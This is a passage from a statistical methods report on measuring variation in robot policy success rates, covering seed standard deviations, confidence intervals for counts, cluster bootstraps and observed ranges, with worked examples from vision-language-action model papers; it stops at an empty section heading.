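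*Embedding Morphology into Transformers for Cross-Robot Policy Learning* (2026) uses ± for half the width of a 95% confidence interval calculated from 300 episodes. This calculation doesn't require repeated runs. At a success rate of 50%, the half-width would be 5.6 percentage points (own calculation), even if a second training run gave a very different policy.

The ± can also report the SD of a difference between success rates. *ZERITH V2.5* (2026) trained variants of a model and a baseline with the same three seeds, subtracted the baseline's success rate from the variant's for each seed, and took the sample SD of the three differences. The paper points out that this SD is not the uncertainty of either model's success rate. The differences can vary little even when both success rates vary a lot, because a good seed may raise both rates by the same amount.

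Even a single paper can use ± in two ways. The main table in *HIVE-Bench* lists DINOv2 as 32.28 ± 1.45, where the ± is the variation in one checkpoint's results between evaluation seeds, not the variation between the three training runs. Liang and colleagues calculated it for each task before combining the tasks.

### Average the tasks first

A benchmark score is usually an average over tasks. To measure how much it varies across runs, researchers should first average the task scores within each run and then take the SD of those averages. *Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics* does this, treating each training seed as a run. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does the same with each test session.

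Shi and colleagues trained VLA models partly in simulation and tested them on a real robot arm with four tasks. They tested each checkpoint in two sessions and published means and population SDs. For OpenVLA trained with their method, only one set of counts fits the published figures (own calculation):

| Task | One session | The other session | Published mean ± population SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 22 of 32 | 15 of 32 | 57.8 ± 10.9% |
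| Push a cube | 24 of 30 | 17 of 30 | 68.3 ± 11.7% |
| Open a drawer | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 35.0 ± 15.0% |
| Close a drawer | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 95.0 ± 5.0% |
| Average of the four rates | 64.7% | 63.4% | 64.0 ± 0.7% |

Every task varied by at least 5 points, but the average varied by only 0.7. The robot did worse on two tasks in the second column and better on the other two, so the changes almost cancelled out in the average. Averaging the four SDs would have given 10.7 points, which describes the variation in a typical task, not in the overall score. The sample SD of all eight percentages together would have been 26 points, mostly because closing a drawer is much easier than opening one (own calculations).

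Shi and colleagues calculated the 0.7 correctly, but it makes the policy look steadier than it probably is. If the episodes were independent, chance alone would give the session averages an SD of about 5 points. Two session averages would then be this close about one time in seven (own calculations).

Liang and colleagues calculated the ± in their main table differently. They squared the SDs of the 12 tasks, added the squares, took the square root and divided by 12. This assumes that the tasks vary independently. For the four robot tasks above, it would give 5.6 points (own calculation), much closer to what chance predicts, because it does not depend on whether the changes happened to cancel. The assumption is reasonable when only luck in testing varies, but a poor training run can lower the results on all tasks together, which this method would miss. For their three training seeds, Liang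 and colleagues averaged the tasks before taking the SD.

Readers can't work out the SD of an average from the SDs of its parts alone. In *Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics*, one policy had SDs of 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 points on the four LIBERO suites, and the SD of its average was 0.2. Another had SDs of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, but the SD of its average rounded to 0.0. The first policy's suite scores must have risen and fallen together across seeds, while the second's offset each other, though with three seeds either pattern could be luck.

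### How little a few runs reveal about the spread

An SD computed from a few runs is an imprecise estimate of the true SD. If results follow a normal distribution, the sample SD of three runs is less than half the true SD in 22% of cases (own calculation).

The uncertainty has an exact form for normally distributed results. The quantity (n − 1)s²/σ² follows a known distribution, called chi-squared with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For three runs, it lies between 0.051 and 7.38 in 95% of cases. Solving for σ gives a 95% interval for the true SD, from √(2/7.38) = 0.52 to √(2/0.051) = 6.3 times the sample SD. The same steps work for other numbers of runs (own calculations):

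| Runs | 95% interval for the true SD, in multiples of the sample SD |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 to 32 |
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 |
| 30 | 0.80 to 1.3 |

The DINOv2 runs have a sample SD of 2.13 points, but the true SD could be from 1.1 to 13.4 points. Three runs are therefore enough to show that results vary, but not to distinguish a fairly stable training method from a very unstable one.

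This also makes it risky to compare SDs. Liang and colleagues trained four encoders three times each. One of them, RADIOv2.5, scored 24.56%, 24.39% and 24.83%, with a sample SD of 0.22. DINOv2's is almost ten times as large, but this does not establish that policies trained with DINOv2 depend more on the seed, because these two encoders have the smallest and largest SDs of the four. Even if all four had the same true SD, the largest and smallest sample SDs would differ by at least this factor about 8% of the time (own calculation).

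A standard deviation over two runs is even less reliable. In the robot test by Shi and colleagues, OpenVLA trained only on real demonstrations succeeded in 2 of 32 pick-and-place attempts in each of two sessions, which they report as 6.3 ± 0.0%. They explain that the zero standard deviation means only that the two sessions had the same success rate. A policy that succeeds 6.25% of the time would have equal success rates in about one in five pairs of sessions (own calculation). They also note that estimating the variation between training seeds would require more trained policies, which they did not have.

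### Ten repetitions of one GR00T test

A paper can show much more about spread with ten runs per condition. *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* uses ten to measure how much the random numbers in the VLA model GR00T-N1.5 alone change its success rate.

The task, from the RoboCasa kitchen simulator, was to move an object from a cabinet to the counter. Each of the five scenes had its own kitchen and object. Every episode in a scene started identically, and only the random numbers inside the model changed. The researchers tested one checkpoint from epoch 20 (after 20 passes through the training data) and one from epoch 80. A run had 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 or 100 episodes per scene (50 to 500 in total), and they repeated each kind of run ten times.

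If the episodes are independent, the SD should shrink with the square root of the number of episodes, so quadrupling the episodes should halve it. The "expected" columns show the best fit of this form to each checkpoint's six SDs (own calculation).

| Episodes per scene | Epoch 20: mean | SD | Expected SD | Epoch 80: mean | SD | Expected SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38.2% | 2.2 | 2.0 | 20.6% | 4.8 | 3.8 |
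| 20 | 38.5% | 1.2 | 1.4 | 20.8% | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| 30 | 39.1% | 1.0 | 1.2 | 21.7% | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 40 | 38.6% | 1.1 | 1.0 | 19.9% | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 50 | 39.0% | 0.8 | 0.9 | 20.0% | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 38.4% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 21.2% | 1.0 | 1.2 |

The paper's data do not support its conclusion that researchers cannot fully control this randomness just by running more trials, even with enough computing power. Under the square-root rule, the SD should fall by a factor of 3.2 when the number of episodes per scene rises from 10 to 100. It fell by a factor of 4.8 at epoch 80 (from 4.8 to 1.0) and by a factor of 2.8 at epoch 20 (from 2.2 to 0.8). An SD from ten runs is uncertain enough to explain both deviations, and nothing in the table suggests that the SD levels off.

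The claim makes more sense as a point about the number of episodes required. According to the paper, running 100 episodes in every scene of all eight RoboCasa tasks would take 4,000 episodes. Reducing the SD to 0.5 points for the epoch-80 checkpoint would take about 600 episodes per scene, or 3,000 for this one task (own calculation). But papers usually compare averages over all eight tasks, which vary less than the result for one task. If the other tasks were as noisy as this one, 100 episodes per scene would give the average an SD of about 0.4 points (own calculation).

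The paper's practical warning is still sound. The epoch-80 checkpoint had an SD of 4.8 points on this task with 10 episodes per scene, which the paper describes as typical of related work. That SD is larger than many claimed improvements, so the researchers also used significance tests.

### Why fixed scenes make the spread small

The paper also observes that the weaker checkpoint, from epoch 80, varied more. For 50 independent episodes with the same success probability p, the SD of the success rate is √(p(1 − p)/50), which is largest when p is 50%. The epoch-20 checkpoint, with a mean of 38.6%, should therefore have varied more, with an SD of 6.9 points against 5.7 for epoch 80 (own calculations), but its SD was only 2.2 points.

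This happens because the five scenes are fixed. Suppose a run has m fixed scenes with r independent episodes in each, and the policy succeeds in scene i with probability pᵢ. One episode in scene i, scored 1 for success and 0 for failure, has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so the average of r such episodes has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/r. The run's success rate is the average over the m scenes, so its variance is the mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over the scenes, divided by mr.

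Now let p be the mean of the pᵢ and V their variance between scenes. (Here it is right to divide by m, because these scenes are the complete test.) The mean of pᵢ² is p² + V, so the mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is p − p² − V. This gives:

**Variance of a run's success rate = (p(1 − p) − V) / (mr)**

If all scenes are equally hard, V is zero and the variance is given by the coin-toss formula. At the other extreme, if the policy always succeeds in some scenes and always fails in the rest, V equals p(1 − p) and the variance is zero. For example, a policy that always solves two scenes out of five will score exactly 40% in every run, however random its movements are.

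The epoch-20 checkpoint was close to this extreme. Its six SDs imply that V was about 0.216, compared with a maximum of 0.237 for a mean of 38.6%. For example, success probabilities of 100%, 90%, 3%, 0% and 0% would give the observed mean and an SD of 2.2 points with 10 episodes per scene (own calculations). The highest of the ten results is also consistent with this, since it was exactly 40% for four of the six run lengths. For the epoch-80 checkpoint, V was only about 0.09 out of a possible 0.164 (own calculation), so more of its episodes had uncertain outcomes. Its results varied more for that reason, not because weak policies are noisier in general.

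The differences between scenes that keep the result steady when the test is repeated would make it vary a lot if the scenes changed. If researchers drew five new scenes for each run, the variance would be V/m + (p(1 − p) − V)/(mr). More episodes per scene shrink the second term but leave the first unchanged. With V at 0.216 and five scenes, the first term alone gives an SD of about 21 points (own calculation). Five scenes give only a rough estimate of V, but this SD is far larger than the 0.8 points found for the epoch-20 checkpoint's success rate on these five scenes with 100 episodes per scene. The 0.8-point SD therefore gives almost no information about how the checkpoint would do in other kitchens.

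The coin-toss formula is therefore a useful comparison for any published SD from repeated tests of one checkpoint. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, π0.5 scored 98.33 ± 0.09% on LIBERO-Spatial in three runs of 500 episodes. The formula gives an SD of about 0.6 points (own calculation). The reported SD may be smaller largely because the scenes were fixed and the same few kept failing, though three runs can also give similar scores by chance.

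On the same suite, GR00T-N1.7 scored 97.60 ± 1.50%, whereas independent episodes with equal chances of success would give an SD of about 0.7 points. Fixed scenes can only reduce the SD, so they can't explain a value this high. Chance would produce an SD this large in fewer than one in 1,000 sets of three runs. The probability that the most extreme of the 24 single-suite results would be this extreme by chance is still only about 2% (own calculations). More likely, something raised or lowered the results of whole runs, so the episodes within a run were not independent.

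### When one training run collapses

The mean and SD describe results well when most of the results lie near the middle, but they can be badly misleading when a training run fails completely. *NS-VLA* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that splits an instruction into steps and feeds them to a small VLA model called VLA-Adapter. A baseline was VLA-Adapter trained without the steps, on only five demonstrations per task. Its three training seeds scored 0.0%, 42.5% and 45.5% on LIBERO-Long.

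The mean is 29.3%, but no run scored within 13 points of it. The sample SD is 25.4 points (own calculation). The individual results suggest a method that usually works and sometimes fails completely, which the mean and SD don't show. A reader who assumes a bell curve would expect most runs to score between about 4% and 55%, most commonly near 29%. Three runs of 3.9%, 29.3% and 54.8% would have the same mean and SD but would suggest a method whose results vary smoothly. Only the individual values distinguish the two cases, and with three runs they take up hardly more space than a mean and an SD.

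Zhu and colleagues list the three values in an appendix. Their main table gives the baseline's success rate as 29.3 ± 14.7%, where the ± is the standard error across the three seeds. For every other single-suite LIBERO success rate, such as the 42.0 ± 3.5% for their own system, the ± is a standard error based on the number of episodes with one trained model. Only the 14.7 includes the effect of retraining. Elsewhere, the paper reports the baseline as 29.5 ± 25.6%, where the ± is an SD and the result comes from a larger test of 500 episodes per seed.

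The choice of summary affects the paper's main result. Zhu and colleagues report that their system beats the strongest baseline on LIBERO-Long by 12.7 points (42.0% versus 29.3%). The collapsed run accounts for all of this lead, since the other two baseline runs average 44.0%. That run should still count, because a method that sometimes fails completely is worse than one that doesn't. But there is little evidence that the new system avoids such failures. It also had only three training runs, which averaged 45.3 ± 9.6% in the larger test, and none collapsed. If each run had a one in three chance of collapsing, all three would still avoid collapse 30% of the time (own calculation).

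The collapsed checkpoint also affected the comparison on LIBERO-Plus, where Zhu and colleagues tested one seed of each model on 1,200 variants. Their system solved 77 more than the baseline. The baseline checkpoint was the one that had collapsed on LIBERO-Long, and it failed all 300 variants of those tasks. On the other 900 variants, the baseline solved 545 and the new system 542. But the collapse was not the only reason for the new system's advantage on the long tasks. Zhu and colleagues also ran all 2,519 long-task variants with a baseline checkpoint from another seed, which solved 31.2% of them, compared with 47.1% for the new system.

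## Confidence intervals for a success rate

Researchers can compute a confidence interval for a success rate from the numbers of successes and failures, which even a single run provides, or from the success rates of several complete runs.

For an interval computed from success counts, the checkpoint is fixed and each episode's outcome is random, as is the scene if a new one is drawn for each episode. For an interval computed from whole runs, whatever the researchers changed between runs, such as the training seed, is random, and whatever they kept the same is fixed.

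### Four intervals from a count

Suppose a policy succeeds in s of n independent episodes, so its measured success rate is p̂ = s/n. The simplest 95% interval is the normal interval:

**p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)**

The square root is the standard error of the success rate. The factor is 1.96 because 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. For 9 successes in 10, the standard error is 9.5 percentage points and the interval runs from 71.4% to 108.6%, although a success rate can't exceed 100%. For 10 successes in 10, p̂(1 − p̂) is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though ten successes don't prove that the policy never fails.

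Both faults arise because the formula calculates the standard error from the measured rate. The Wilson interval instead contains every true success probability p for which the measured rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of p, with the standard error calculated from p itself. If p is 60%, the standard error for ten episodes is 15.5 points. A measured rate of 90% is then 1.94 standard errors away, so 60% belongs to the interval. If p is 59%, the distance is 1.99 standard errors, so 59% does not belong. The exact ends, with z = 1.96, are:

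**(p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)**

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities rather than a normal approximation. For s observed successes, the lower end of the 95% interval is the success probability at which s or more successes would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the one at which s or fewer would. For 10 successes in 10 runs, the lower end solves p¹⁰ = 0.025, which gives 69.2%. The upper end is 100%, since a policy that always succeeds would also produce this result.

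The fourth method is Bayesian. The researcher starts with a probability distribution for p and updates it with the results to get the posterior distribution. If all values of p are equally likely beforehand, the posterior is **Beta(s + 1, n − s + 1)**. Its density is proportional to pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ and its mean is (s + 1)/(n + 2). The Toyota Research Institute team reports this posterior in its study of large behavior models, and Kress-Gazit and colleagues made the same starting assumption for their pancake task.

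For 9 successes in 10, the posterior is Beta(10, 2). Its mean is 83.3%, and its middle 95% runs from 58.7% to 97.7%. It also gives probabilities for other statements, such as a 68% chance that the policy's true success rate is above 80% (own calculations). The method's weakness is its starting assumption that all success rates are equally likely. Someone who has seen many similar policies succeed about half the time would not consider 5% and 50% equally likely before the test, and with only ten episodes the assumption still noticeably affects the result.

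The table compares the four methods. The last column shows how often each method's interval would contain the true success rate if that rate were 90% and researchers repeated a ten-episode test many times. All values were calculated for this report.

| Interval | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | How often it contains a true rate of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 71.4% to 108.6% | 100% to 100% | 65% |
| Wilson | 59.6% to 98.2% | 72.2% to 100% | 93% |
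| Clopper-Pearson | 55.5% to 99.7% | 69.2% to 100% | 99% |
| Middle 95% of the Beta posterior | 58.7% to 97.7% | 71.5% to 99.8% | 93% |

The normal interval does badly because a policy with a true success rate of 90% succeeds in all ten episodes 35% of the time, and the interval then shrinks to the single point 100% and misses the true rate. The Wilson interval contains the true rate about 95% of the time on average, though less often for some true rates. The Clopper-Pearson interval always contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, but it is wider than necessary for most true rates.

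The posterior interval for 10 successes in 10 trials stops at 99.8%, although 100% is the most probable value, because it leaves out 2.5% of the probability at each end. Taking the 95% of the distribution with the highest density instead gives 76.2% to 100% (own calculation).

The choice of method makes little difference when there are many episodes and the success rate is near 50%. For the OpenVLA run with 258 successes in 500 episodes, all four methods give about 47% to 56% (own calculation). But many VLA models now succeed in nearly every LIBERO episode, and the normal interval is unreliable when there are only a few failures, even in a large test. The Wilson interval is just as easy to compute, so there is little reason to use the normal one for counts.

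### A tighter lower bound

Someone deciding whether to deploy a policy may care only about how low its success rate could be. A one-sided 95% lower bound suits this purpose because it places the whole 5% risk of error on the lower side. The Clopper-Pearson lower bound is the success probability at which at least as many successes as were observed would occur 5% of the time. Because the number of successes is always a whole number, the bound can take only a few values, and it is usually lower than 95% confidence requires.

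Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, use a little-known bound from the statistics literature that removes this slack. The researcher draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and finds the p for which:

**P(fewer than s successes) + U × P(exactly s successes) = 0.95**

This is the Clopper-Pearson bound when U = 0. A larger U raises the bound. The confidence is exactly 95% when averaged over all draws. Among bounds with that confidence, this one falls short of the true success rate by the smallest amount on average, whatever the true rate is.

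For 10 successes in 10, the equation simplifies to p¹⁰(1 − U) = 0.05. The bound is 74.1% for U = 0 and 79.4% for U = 0.5. If U is above 0.95, the equation has no solution and the rule sets the bound to 100%. So one in twenty researchers with ten successes in ten would report a lower bound of 100%, meaning that the policy never fails (own calculations). That is an absurd claim about a single policy, even though the procedure as a whole errs in only 5% of tests.

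Vincent and colleagues applied the bound to a robot that pours ice from a red cup into a sink. The robot succeeded in 38 of 50 episodes with harmless new objects on the table, which gave a lower bound of 64.1%. It succeeded in 4 of 50 with another red object in view, which gave a lower bound of 3.5%. A user who needs a success rate of 60% could therefore accept the robot's performance in the first setting but not the second.

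The gain over the older method was small here. The Clopper-Pearson bound for 38 successes in 50 episodes is 64.0%, and the new bound could have been anywhere from 64.0% to 66.2%, depending on U. With 9 successes in 10, the new bound could be anywhere from 60.6% to 74.1% (own calculations), so it helps most when there are few episodes, but its value then depends heavily on the draw of U. Two laboratories with identical results would publish different bounds, and a careless laboratory could redraw U until it got a bound it liked. The Clopper-Pearson bound is easier to defend in a published table.

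### Intervals from whole runs

For n independent runs, the usual 95% interval for the mean is:

**mean ± t × SD / √n**

The multiplier t depends on the number of runs and is larger than 1.96 because an SD estimated from only a few runs is uncertain. The last column shows how often an interval that uses 1.96 instead of t would contain the true mean if the results follow a normal distribution. The last two columns were calculated for this report.

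| Runs | t | Half-width of the interval, in multiples of the SD | Share of intervals containing the true mean if 1.96 replaces t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.48 | 81% |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.24 | 88% |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.72 | 92% |

Going from three runs to five halves the interval, partly because the mean becomes more precise but mostly because t falls.

*Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics* reports enough data to compare an interval based on episodes with one based on runs. In a simulated task that requires holding down a button for 3.0 to 3.5 seconds, a baseline policy with a recurrent memory was trained with three seeds and tested for 50 episodes per seed. It succeeded in 18.7% of episodes, with an SD of 3.1 points across seeds. The paper gives a 95% interval of 13.2% to 25.7% based on the episodes, which matches the Wilson formula for 28 successes in 150.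 The corresponding interval over the three runs would be 11.1% to 26.3% (own calculations). The two intervals are similar here, but if one seed had produced all 28 successes, the run interval would have been much wider while the episode interval stayed the same.

The t formula assumes that run results roughly follow a normal distribution, and it can give impossible success rates. For the VLA-Adapter baseline whose training runs scored 0.0%, 42.5% and 45.5%, it gives an interval from about −34% to 93% (own calculation). The width of the interval still shows that these three runs don't give a precise estimate of the mean.

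### Three training runs on the same 1,506 tasks

The two kinds of interval are further apart for JAM (Wan), one of the two models with three training runs in *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*. On the same 1,506 LIBERO-Plus tasks, with one episode each, its checkpoints scored 64.54%, 64.28% and 65.01%, which gives the mean of 64.61% and the sample SD of 0.37 points. The paper gives no interval for this success rate, but its data are enough to calculate both kinds (own calculations):

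| What varies | Calculation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 4.30 × 0.37 / √3 = 0.9 points | 63.7% to 65.5% |
| Tasks | 1.96 × √(0.646 × 0.354 / 1,506) = 2.4 points | 62.2% to 67.0% |

The narrower interval measures uncertainty from variation between training runs. If the researchers trained the model many more times and tested every checkpoint on these 1,506 tasks, the average would probably lie within about 0.9 points of 64.6%. The interval does not account for the possibility that these tasks happened to be easy.

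The wider interval estimates a checkpoint's success rate on other tasks of the same kind. The researchers drew the 1,506 tasks at random from LIBERO-Plus, so the most concrete example is the checkpoint's score on the whole benchmark. The interval for that score is slightly narrower, about ±2.2 points (own calculation), because the sample already covers 15% of the benchmark.

Pooling all three runs as 4,518 independent episodes gives an interval of ±1.4 points (own calculation). This is too narrow for new tasks, because the test contains only 1,506 tasks, and it doesn't account for differences between the three checkpoints.

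For a claim about newly trained checkpoints on new tasks, uncertainty comes from both training and tasks, with standard errors of 0.21 and 1.23 points. Their squares add, so the combined standard error is about 1.25 points (own calculation), hardly more than for tasks alone. More training runs would therefore make this success rate only slightly more precise, and testing on more of LIBERO-Plus would help much more.

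### When episodes are not independent

All the count intervals require independent episodes with the same probability of success. Vincent and colleagues note that researchers break this requirement if they keep testing until enough favourable results have come in, or if they test while conditions drift, for instance as the sun sets. They advise researchers to fix the number of episodes and the rule for choosing starting conditions before the first episode.

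If each episode starts from a new scene drawn at random, every episode has the same probability of success before the draw, even if some scenes are harder than others. That probability is the average over all scenes. Episodes that share a scene, however, are not independent. A robot that fails to reach a cup in one corner will probably fail again from the same start, so a second attempt adds little information about other scenes. Statisticians call a group of related episodes like these a cluster.

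How much the repeats are worth depends on the correlation ρ between two episodes from the same scene. It is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between scenes: ρ = V / (p(1 − p)), where V is the variance of the success probability between scenes. With m scenes and r episodes in each, the test is as informative about new scenes as this number of independent episodes:

**effective number of episodes = mr / (1 + (r − 1)ρ)**

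If ρ is 0, every episode counts in full. If ρ is 1, only the number of scenes matters.

The GR00T checkpoint from epoch 20 was tested in five kitchen scenes. Its V of 0.216 and mean of 38.6% give a ρ of 0.91, so the 500 episodes provide only as much evidence about new kitchens as about 5.5 independent episodes would. The count formula gives ±4.3 points, but the real uncertainty is more than ±40 points (own calculations).

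Episodes can also cluster by task, and the effect on the interval varies even within one paper. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* compares two of its models with older ones on the 40 LIBERO tasks, with 50 matched episodes per task. It calculates intervals for the gains by resampling whole tasks. For a gain of 1.15 points, the interval was 0.20 to 2.10, almost the same as independent episodes would give. For a gain of 3.85 points, it was 1.00 to 7.40, while independent episodes would give about 2.6 to 5.1 (own calculations). The second gain came mostly from the Goal and Long suites, so it depends much more on which tasks are in the benchmark.

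### The cluster bootstrap

Bootstrapping estimates how much a result might have varied by repeatedly resampling the collected data. A cluster bootstrap resamples related episodes as a group.

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, used this method to study what robots do when they receive no instruction. They ran six checkpoints on LIBERO-Goal with an empty instruction, using 20 starting scenes from each of ten tasks. One checkpoint completed some task in 63.0% of its 200 episodes, although nobody had asked for one. Scenes from the same task tend to produce similar behaviour, so the bootstrap draws tasks first and scenes second:

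1. Draw ten tasks at random from the ten, with replacement. Some tasks will appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. For each task drawn, draw 20 of its 20 scenes in the same way.
3. Calculate the success rate, or here the rate of uninstructed completions, over the resulting 200 episodes.
4. Repeat the first three steps thousands of times.
5. Sort the rates and remove the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The remaining rates span the 95% interval.

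For the checkpoint above, the bootstrap gave an interval of 54.0% to 71.5%. The normal formula, which treats all 200 episodes as independent, would give 56.3% to 69.7%. The bootstrap interval is 1.3 times as wide, so the 200 episodes estimate the success rate about as precisely as 117 independent ones would. Across the six checkpoints, the bootstrap intervals were 1.1 to 1.5 times as wide as the normal ones (own calculations).

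The same logic applies to repeated whole runs on a fixed list of scenes. He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, added a specialist policy to a VLA model for scenes where failure looked likely. They ran both systems three times on the 2,000 official LIBERO scenes, for a total of 6,000 episodes per system. The average failure rate was 1.87% for the original model and 1.40% for the new system, a difference of 0.47 percentage points.

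He and colleagues grouped the 6,000 episodes by scene and averaged the three results from each, so a scene with two successes and one failure counts as a failure rate of one third. They then resampled scenes with replacement within each task 100,000 times, keeping both systems' results for a scene together. The 95% interval for the difference between the systems was 0.12 to 0.82 points. When they resampled whole tasks instead, the interval widened to 0.07 to 0.98 points.

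Both versions are valid. The narrower interval comes from drawing scenes within the 40 fixed tasks, so it applies to other scenes in those tasks. Drawing whole tasks treats them as a sample, so the wider interval applies to similar tasks outside LIBERO. A claim of general improvement requires the wider interval.

When all the results are the same, a bootstrap interval has no width, just as with the normal formula. None of the six checkpoints that Jang and colleagues tested ever held still under an empty instruction, and when the count is 0 of 200, every bootstrap draw also gives 0%. For such cases they sensibly use the Wilson interval, which runs from 0% to 1.9%. However, the Wilson formula treats the 200 episodes as independent, so the true upper end is probably somewhat higher.

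The method also needs a reasonable number of clusters. A bootstrap has no equivalent of the t multiplier, so with only ten tasks the interval tends to be too narrow. With three runs it is useless, because the 95% interval is just the observed range. The chance of drawing the lowest run three times is 1 in 27, or 3.7%, so removing the lowest 2.5% of draws never removes the lowest result, and the same is true at the top (own calculation).

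### When some episodes count more than others

Formulas based on counts also require every episode to have the same weight. In a study by He and colleagues, policies were tested on a real robot that had to put a banana on a plate. Failures are rare in random scenes, so the researchers chose risky scenes more often than they would normally occur. To correct for this, they weighted each episode by the scene's normal probability divided by the probability with which they had chosen it. They estimated that their system had a failure rate of 3.72%.

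The test had 50 episodes, but a few large weights can dominate a weighted average. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, (ΣW)² / ΣW², which equals the number of episodes if all weights are the same. Here it was only 12.4. The researchers bootstrapped whole episodes with their weights and found a 95% interval of 1.31% to 6.63%. That is quite narrow for about a dozen effective episodes, so it is best treated as a rough guide. The Wilson formula with n = 50 is unsuitable for a weighted rate.

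### What the 95% means

A policy with 9 successes in 10 trials has a 95% Wilson interval of 59.6% to 98.2%. The 95% means that if the set of 10 trials were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true success rate. The 95% is not the probability that the true rate lies in this particular interval, because the true rate is fixed and is either in the interval or not.

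In simulation, Vincent and colleagues calculated 100 lower bounds on the success rate for each of five tasks, using 40 episodes per bound. They took the success rate in 1,000 other episodes as the true rate. Depending on the task, 90 to 97 of the 100 bounds were at or below the true rate. Someone who runs a single real test gets one bound and cannot tell whether it is one of the few that are too high. A Bayesian interval does give a probability that the policy's success rate lies within it, but only for someone who accepts the starting assumption about that rate.

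A 95% confidence interval for the mean is also too narrow to contain 95% of future runs. For JAM (Wan), the interval over three runs was ±0.9 points. An interval with a 95% chance of containing the result of a fourth training run would be twice as wide, about ±1.8 points. The mean of a repeated experiment also has less than a 95% chance of falling inside the first interval. For two large experiments of equal size, the chance is about 83%, because both means are uncertain (own calculations).

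In a table with many intervals, some will probably be wrong. If a paper gives a 95% interval for each of the 40 LIBERO tasks, on average about two intervals will miss the true success rate. When Vincent and colleagues wanted 95% confidence that two bounds both held, they calculated each at 97.5%. Checking whether two policies' intervals overlap is also a poor way to tell whether the policies differ.

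A confidence interval reflects only the sources of variation included in its calculation. He et al. state that their intervals leave out the uncertainty from training seeds, from fitting the failure-prediction model, and from choosing the threshold at which the specialist takes over.

### Which interval suits which design

| Design of the test | Suitable 95% interval | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
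| One checkpoint, one episode in each of many randomly drawn scenes | Wilson, or Clopper-Pearson if the confidence must never fall below 95% | This checkpoint in other scenes of the same kind |
| The same, with few episodes and a need for direct probability statements | Beta posterior, with the starting assumption stated | The same |
| The same, with a minimum success rate to meet | One-sided Clopper-Pearson bound, or the tighter bound by Vincent and colleagues | How low the success rate could be |
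| One checkpoint, several episodes per scene | Bootstrap that draws whole scenes | This checkpoint in other scenes |
| One checkpoint, several tasks, and a claim about tasks in general | Cluster bootstrap that draws tasks first | This checkpoint on similar tasks |
| One checkpoint, several complete runs on the same list of scenes | t interval over the runs | The average on that list only |
| Several training runs, all tested on the same tasks | t interval over the runs | The training method on those tasks |
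| Episodes with unequal weights | Bootstrap of whole episodes with their weights | The success rate under the normal mix of scenes |

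## The lowest and highest observed run

The observed range, the lowest and highest result, is the simplest summary of repeated runs. Both ends are scores the policy achieved, which isn't always true of a mean or of the mean plus or minus an SD. For the VLA-Adapter baseline, the range of 0.0% to 45.5% makes the collapsed training run obvious, while the mean and SD do not.

The range can also reveal less dramatic lopsidedness. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldToken*, trained 50 robot policies on simulated RoboCasa kitchen tasks, using five model sizes, five amounts of training data and two training seeds. They ran each final checkpoint three times on the same 1,150 episodes (50 for each of 23 tasks) and published all 150 results. Two policies trained on 2,900 demonstrations per task have almost the same SD:

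| Model size | Three runs | Mean ± sample SD | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 million parameters | 55.04%, 55.48%, 52.70% | 54.41 ± 1.50% | 52.70% to 55.48% |
| 649 million parameters | 57.65%, 60.52%, 58.26% | 58.81 ± 1.51% | 57.65% to 60.52% |

The first policy had two similar runs and a worse one, while the second had two similar runs and a better one. The SD doesn't show this difference, because squaring each run's distance from the mean removes whether the run was above or below it. With three runs, a reader can also calculate the middle result by multiplying the mean by three and subtracting the lowest and highest results.

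For three runs, the range adds almost no information about spread beyond the SD, since it always lies between 1.73 and 2 times the sample SD (own calculation). With many runs, the range depends only on the lowest and highest, so ten runs between 0% and 45% could include one collapse or five. The range is therefore most useful alongside the mean and SD, as in the ten GR00T repetitions.

### Three evaluations of 50 policies

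For the median policy in *WorldToken*, the best and worst of the three runs were 1.39 percentage points apart. The largest gap was 4.09 points. Yang and colleagues also calculate a relative range, the gap divided by the mean, which had a median of 3.40%, a third quartile of 5.09% and a maximum of 14.24%.

The maximum relative range comes from a weak policy that scored 20.35%, 17.65% and 18.78%, a gap of 2.70 points. The policy with the 4.09-point gap had a relative range of only 6.9%, because it succeeded about three times as often. The relative range also depends on whether one counts successes or failures. For the weak policy, the same 2.70 points are only 3.3% of the mean failure rate (own calculations). A gap in percentage points is the same for successes and failures, and a low success rate does not inflate it.

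The three runs used the same scenes and seeds. They differed only because the policy's random actions and the simulator do not repeat exactly, so the ranges do not measure variation across scenes. The ranges are still large compared with the differences between similar policies. The four larger models, trained with 2,900 demonstrations per task and the first training seed, had means between 58.81% and 59.65%, a gap of 0.84 points that is smaller than the range of any one of the four. Yang and colleagues warn that many small differences between their strong policies fall within the variation from retesting.

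### Why more runs widen the range

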